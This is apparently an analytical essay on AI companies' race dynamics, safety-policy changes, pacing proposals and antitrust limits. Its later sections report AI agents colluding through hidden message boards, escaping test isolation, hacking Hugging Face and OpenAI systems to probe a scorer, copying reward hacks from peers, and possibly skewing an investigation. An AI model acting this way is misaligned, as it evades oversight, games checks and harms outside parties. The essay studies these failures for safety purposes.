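The figures published in 2026 are consistent with both views that Toner and colleagues described after the 2025 workshop, that progress will accelerate and that it will plateau. Someone who expects acceleration can extrapolate the rise from 1% to 26%, as the writer Benjamin Todd did in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Todd concluded that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Someone who expects a plateau can argue that AI has taken over the most routine quarter of the work, and that its share will stop rising when it reaches the tasks that need research judgement.

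METR's central estimate is similarly open to disagreement, since a single improvement in how researchers work, such as having AI implement their experiments, could also have produced it. Scores from the next year or two would help distinguish compounding gains from a single improvement. If AI's contributions compound, the pace should keep rising, perhaps from twice the old rate to three or four times. If the gain was a single improvement, the pace should level off and then fall as the remaining problems get harder. A pace that stayed at twice the old rate would be ambiguous. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to help more each month to sustain it, but just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

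The kind of work that AI takes over would be more revealing than the total share. If a company reported that AI was choosing research directions and running its largest training projects with little supervision, people who expect a plateau would lose their main reason for expecting one. If the share rose to 60% but people still did those jobs, the case for a plateau would look much stronger. Harder tests of open-ended work would also help, since METR's estimate covers only tasks that someone can specify clearly.

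It would also help to know how fast Anthropic's algorithms are becoming more efficient, the rate that mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it has withheld.

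## How companies have behaved under competition

People who worry about a race expect a company with close rivals to check its AI less, because checking takes time. Many company decisions fit this prediction, but it is harder to show that rivalry caused them. Sometimes a company names its rivals as the reason. Otherwise, the evidence is usually the timing of a launch or accounts from anonymous staff.

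### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has been unusually open about changing a safety rule because of rivals. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, came out in September 2023 and listed the safeguards that models would need at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

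Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide list unilaterally. The table below compares the versions, and the earlier clauses on rivals are taken from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

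| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
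| February 2026 | For models that could greatly speed up research, Anthropic delays if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | The rivals' progress and conduct decide whether it has to delay |

Neither promise to delay in the 2026 version applies if three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every rival is safe. If the argument about a race is right, this situation would bring the most trouble. It may also be the usual one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

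Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the change. It describes a "collective action problem" in which a careful company pauses, careless ones carry on, and the world ends up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That is good evidence that rivalry influenced the decision, but it may not be the full explanation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race it expected. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Keeping the old pledge could also have become very expensive, which would give a company a motive to drop it even without rivals close behind.

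The new policy also added checks. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors in July.

The change matters for an intelligence explosion because the policy has a separate threshold for AI research, which Anthropic is close to crossing. Under version 3.0, crossing it doesn't automatically stop anything, but Anthropic promises to log all critical development work, test its models systematically for bad behaviour and publish the results for outside review. It thinks every developer that reaches this threshold should make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals, but it doesn't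 promise to wait until it can make that argument itself.

### Rules that loosen when a rival's do

Other companies also consider their rivals in their safety rules. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had frameworks that allowed them to compare their own models' risks with those of competitors' models.

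OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had none. Its April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework didn't mention rivals either. In February 2025 the company added that its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, though it may still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

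A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this standard excludes a model that only matches a competitor's dangerous model.

These clauses are sensible in principle, because if anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company may achieve little by blocking the same request. But the second company first has to establish that the other model is as capable and as poorly protected as it seems. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, since they struggle to measure their own models and often keep their safeguards secret from each other.

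Even a correct comparison can mislead. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless product adds to the damage. Small concessions can also add up. If companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each accepts 5% more risk than the last, the risk is 63% higher after ten turns. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this, as long as OpenAI could tell how protective the other developer was.

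The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards are documented, but the companies' motive for including them is partly a guess. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may fear strict safeguards would put them at a disadvantage, but note that none of the frameworks gave this as a reason. The clauses also aren't evidence that any company has relaxed its safeguards.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI is still competing, and it decides for itself whether a rival fits that description.

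### Shorter safety tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch on schedule in May. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that rivalry explains the deadline, but this is an inference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

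The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and linked the change to pressure to keep a competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities had turned up only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

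Both accounts could be right. Automated tests can check in hours what once took weeks, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to use them. But a shorter testing period can miss unexpected problems that testers would find only in the second month. The reports are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI gave up some chances to find problems, but weaker evidence of how much danger this added.

### Decisions that cost companies time

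Companies have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. It waited until June to launch a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards.

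These delays probably cost the companies sales, which suggests that companies don't always put competition first. The delays are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Withholding it might even free computing power for that research.

A pause in training is more relevant to the feedback loop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been forced to pause training its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused while its rivals continued, but only after an accident, and the argument about a race is mostly about precautions that companies skip before anything has gone wrong.

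Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to give outsiders access, which could help rivals trust each other's promises but risks embarrassing the company that grants it. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

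Dave Karpf, who has long written critically about technology executives' manifestos, doubts that METR's arrangement with Anthropic will change much. Amodei compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop.

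### The calls for a slowdown

If companies are racing only because their rivals are, they should welcome a way to slow down together. In 2026, several companies began asking for one.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The call came at the end of the Anthropic Institute's essay on AI that builds its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the proposal as a pause that developers would coordinate and verify. These conditions make it very different from the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, because Anthropic was asking for the option to stop when others did and did not offer to stop first.

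That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was still asking governments for more conventional measures. He compared AI to aircraft and wanted outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers, including automated research that could make the others worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. He thought stricter measures might become necessary soon, but advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them.

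In their July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that companies face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back an international framework. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, also published a plan for a verified slowdown in July.

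The petition is some of the most direct testimony that competition discourages caution, because the people who signed it develop AI themselves. But it isn't entirely independent of their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do has an interest in attributing the problem to competition.

On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much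 about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

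Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, responded on X that "Dario is right". Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. One would expect these responses from rivals who would rather slow down together than race, but agreeing in public is easy and doesn't commit anyone to a date or a limit.

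### How much Anthropic slowed down

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait until January to start pretraining its next models, instead of starting in November. He wanted to use the delay, which would last six weeks or more, to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could filter out misuse better. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Constantin notes that no particular incident had caused the delay, unlike OpenAI's pause in July.

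Nine months after dropping its pledge on the ground that a lone pause might backfire, Anthropic delayed a major training run by six weeks without a promise from any other company. The delay is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. Six weeks may have been about as long as Anthropic could wait, or it may have been short enough to do the company little harm. Researchers can also keep improving the methods they will use in January while pretraining is delayed.

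Anthropic added a waiting period aimed at the feedback loop: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe thing was to stop. He had understood Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

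A rough calculation supports him. Suppose research goes 20% faster with a new model than with the previous one. If Anthropic spends 14 days working with the old model, it does 14 days' worth of research instead of 16.8, so it loses less than three days of progress.

The wait would matter more in an intelligence explosion, because it limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. According to Parekh, who cites Reuters, Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would allow between four and six.

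Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The law might therefore provide that time, at least if older models made little progress during the waits. The voluntary version would not, because its six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks.

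### What each obstacle does

A slowdown that depends on trust needs verification. A company can see when a rival launches a product, but not whether the rival is letting a new model do research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its rivals are careful or whether it has a clear lead. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for this reason. They could check, for instance, that a company was respecting a 60-day wait.

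Competition with China limits how long American companies can wait. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The petition's supporters face the same worry, and Axios adds that Chinese models with freely available weights are closing the gap. But if the American companies together are some months ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to slow down without any of them falling behind another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as accepting that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter controls on chips.

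Competition with China is a reason to keep a slowdown short or to seek a wider agreement, but it does little to justify a race among companies in California. Slowing down would be harder if China caught up, because the United States would have no lead to give up.

Antitrust law hinders agreements between the companies. American law bans competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and a promise by the four largest AI developers to improve their products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe.

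On 18 September four paying chatbot users filed a lawsuit of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their allegation that the companies made a deal largely in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders endorsed it, and that coordination began with the July petition. The plaintiffs say subscribers would get less for their money as a result.

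According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. On their view, OpenAI did nothing wrong a week later when it paused training for a second time. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a closed test environment.

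The companies can legally slow down alone, but they say competition keeps them from doing so, and it may be illegal for them to agree to slow down together. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid both problems, and antitrust law would hardly stand in its way. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Under an exemption, the companies would choose the limits themselves instead of Congress choosing them by law.

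Many of the investors funding the race expect fast growth. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. An executive who announces a slowdown might expect the share price to drop, which would make it harder to raise money for chips. But in the one direct test so far, Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait.

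One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or hoped that a legal limit on the speed of AI development would also hold back Anthropic's rivals. Still, it counts against any company's claim that its investors would never tolerate caution.

### Trapped by rivals, or using them as an excuse

A company that warns about a race while taking part in it may sincerely want everyone to slow down but believe that stopping alone would achieve little. Or it may want to keep going and use its rivals as an excuse. Outsiders can't see executives' motives, but they can look at what the company does when it can't blame its rivals.

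A company trapped in a race should support laws that bind everyone, including itself. In some respects, Amodei's record on this is better than his critics allow. He has called for compulsory testing, a legal speed limit and a government power to block dangerous models. In November he wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that following them should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both of these points.

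The company's lobbying has been less consistent. The Next Web reported in October on a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a much higher bar than the one in Amodei's June essay. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called imprecise. The episode fits the less charitable reading better, though a company might propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one can't pass.

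A company trapped in a race should also slow down when it is ahead. Anthropic has committed to this in its policy. If it had a clear lead with a model that could greatly accelerate research, it would have to delay until it could show that the risk was contained. The size of its lead therefore matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is winning the race and argues that the winner should not set the pace, while Amodei emphasises how close the companies are. If Anthropic had a clear lead and carried on without meeting this condition, it would be hard to blame its rivals.

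A company can both be under real pressure from rivals and profit from giving in to it. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but observes that his concern did not lead him to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares to the public.

### Anthropic's critics and its defence

The harshest version of the charge came on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of a "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that Anthropic was the most guilty of all the AI companies and accused it of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improving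 AI was its competitive advantage.

The institute cites several episodes as evidence of this. In 2023, according to a leaked presentation, Anthropic was already pitching investors on an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". The company declined to back a California safety bill until lawmakers had removed key provisions, and in 2026 it gave up its pledge to pause. Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to campaign for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

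The list makes a fair case that Anthropic saw the danger early and built towards it anyway, but a weaker case that Anthropic is the worst offender. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, and Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its delay. Critics also know more about Anthropic because it has disclosed more. For example, the institute cites METR's assessment, which depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

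Four months earlier, the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, had given Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The two judgements are compatible. The index compares companies with each other, so the best of them could still be doing something unacceptable. A company with good safety practices could also do the most to speed up a race if it was the best at building AI.

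Anthropic defends its presence in the industry by arguing that it makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

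He admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He says in a footnote that the strategy also works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines the case for staying in front. Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards both superintelligence and its own safety standards, which he considers badly inadequate. If Anthropic could exert some of the same influence from second place, the extra influence from leading has to be worth the extra acceleration.

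The history of safety frameworks gives some support both to the idea of a race to the top and to the worry that competition weakens safeguards. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and thirteen organisations had one within about two years. According to GovAI, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In October 2024, however, Anthropic broadened its clause allowing exceptions because of rivals' conduct, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own within six months. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, but if they did, its influence can spread exceptions as well as good practices.

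The effect of Anthropic doing as Aguirre asks is harder to predict. In Gan's model, a company that cut back alone reduced the risk, but far less than a rule for all companies would. The real effect could be larger, because when a leading company slows down, its rivals feel less pressure, or smaller, because its researchers might take their knowledge to those rivals.

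## Would superintelligence come by accident?

Anthropic's critics accuse it of building self-improving AI on purpose, while many people who fear a race warn that superintelligence could arrive without anyone deciding to build it. Both could be right, because people use the word "accident" for at least three different outcomes:

- Nobody wanted superintelligence. A company keeps improving a coding assistant for its customers, and the work leads to something far cleverer than anyone there was trying to build.
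- Superintelligence came too soon. A company wanted it, but only after five years of safety research, and its automated researchers got there in two.
- Superintelligence escaped control. A company built it on purpose and on schedule, then found that nobody could correct it or shut it down.

Superintelligence that came too soon would also be more likely to escape control, because safety researchers would have had less time to prepare.

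### What the companies say they want

At least one AI company leader appears to want superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research, and he imagined fitting a decade of research into a year or even a month. In another line from the essay, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, he predicted that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", Fortune (2026) reports.

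On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he told staff he was fully committed to having Meta "lead the way". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves.

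Some start-ups exist to build AI that improves itself. Recursive Superintelligence had fewer than 30 employees in May 2026, but investors valued it at more than $4 billion, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the start-up's launch announcement, which called self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". In July, Amazon (2026) published the start-up's announcement of a $410 million deal to run its automated research on Amazon's computers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to launch another company, Discovery Loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs.

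Companies use "superintelligence" loosely in such announcements. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals, so it need not be much smarter than they are. Meta's statements are therefore weaker evidence than those of Recursive, which raised its money specifically to build AI that improves itself.

A weaker version of the idea that nobody wants the outcome is still plausible. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each company could intend every step it takes and still help produce a pace that none of them would have chosen together. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but adds that he doesn't necessarily think greatly speeding up the research is the right thing for the field to do collectively.

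### Could it come sooner than planned?

By its own account, OpenAI has kept to its timetable so far. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 Altman promised AI that could work as a research intern in 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company judged it had met the first target, which it defined as carrying out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". This is some evidence that OpenAI can predict its own progress, although the company both defined the target and decided whether it had been met.

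But the timetable ends where an explosion might start. Suppose AI took over all of OpenAI's research in March 2028, and the first doubling of its software's efficiency took six months. Depending on the returns to research, progress could be ten times as fast by late 2029, not reach that speed until 2032, or slow down. Nobody knows what the returns will be, so OpenAI can plan when to automate its research much more easily than what happens afterwards.

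In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe the 2028 goal more cautiously, as AI doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They expect AI's own research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI had already warned in its first safety framework, in 2023, that a burst of gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer).

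A company might also fail to notice how much progress it had made. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and he finds it increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable a model is. A training run can also go worse than expected, which would delay superintelligence.

Even if a company stayed on schedule, everyone else could be taken by surprise. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". A plan that only the company has seen does little to help a legislature that needs three years to pass a law.

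### The Hugging Face break-in

No company says it wants superintelligence that it can't control. In November 2025 OpenAI said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race*. Whether that covers a company's internal use depends on what counts as deploying, and an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company before it released anything. How well companies supervise the agents they already use internally gives some indication of how well they would supervise an automated research workforce.

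In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found ways to communicate and to get online, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results might help the group.

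The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They could already produce the answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in was unnecessary.

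The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part anyway. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
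| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Staff respond to an outage, and their repairs happen to wipe the messages |
| 8 July | Agents have set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it starts stopping the evaluations |

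The 27 June entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

This is strong evidence that a large group of AI agents inside a leading company can pursue a project of its own for days before the people in charge understand it. Individual employees saw parts of the project much earlier, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant. A company that automated its research would have far more agent activity to understand and fewer people who knew it in detail.

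The conditions were unusually permissive, though. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things and had switched off some of the protections that its customers' models have. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

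None of these cases shows an AI system improving itself beyond its makers' plans. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down once it understood what they were doing, so this was a failure of oversight and not a full loss of control. The closest thing to self-improvement happened in training, where OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in forbidden ways, which may have taught the model to do so more often. Any such change was unplanned, but it is very different from a model designing a more capable successor.

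### Cheating that spreads

We can't tell from the break-in how much the agents influenced each other, because nobody ran the same test without the messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required, which the instructions prohibited.

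The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for about 80% of the agents. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
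| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated too. That is perhaps the most worrying figure for a company that relies on reviewers, because agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. In one experiment, nothing had marked the cheat as accepted, and 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

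Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. How far cheating spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30% within a few rounds on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

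All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, automated AI research would be set up in much the same way, with many agents building on each other's results and a computer marking most of the work. If the computer accepted a fake improvement, thousands of agents might copy the trick. This could slow an intelligence explosion, because the company would be building on gains that weren't real. The company would also know less about what its models could do and how they behaved.

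### Finding failures in time

An optimist can reply that companies find such failures and fix them. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and stopped it on the company's systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI then paused some training, isolated its test systems better and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires models' written reasoning to be monitored during tests like this one. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

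These are real improvements, and an early failure that does limited damage can make later systems safer. But the repairs on 5 July show that engineers can fix a fault without understanding its cause. The agents were communicating again within three days.

Faster research would also leave less time to find the next failure. The first unauthorised message came 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. At twice the old pace of research, 68 days would bring about four and a half months of progress. At ten times the old pace, they would bring nearly two years' worth, and the company might have replaced the misbehaving model several times before anyone noticed a problem. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

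METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm.

AI can also speed up this work. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not have studied them in the time available without AI agents. But those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

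A company can avoid some of this delay by stopping first and investigating afterwards. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule works at any speed of research, but a pause loses more progress as research accelerates. At ten times the old pace, a company that pauses for a week loses what used to be ten weeks of progress. If a rival were close behind, the company would be tempted to decide that the alarm was false.
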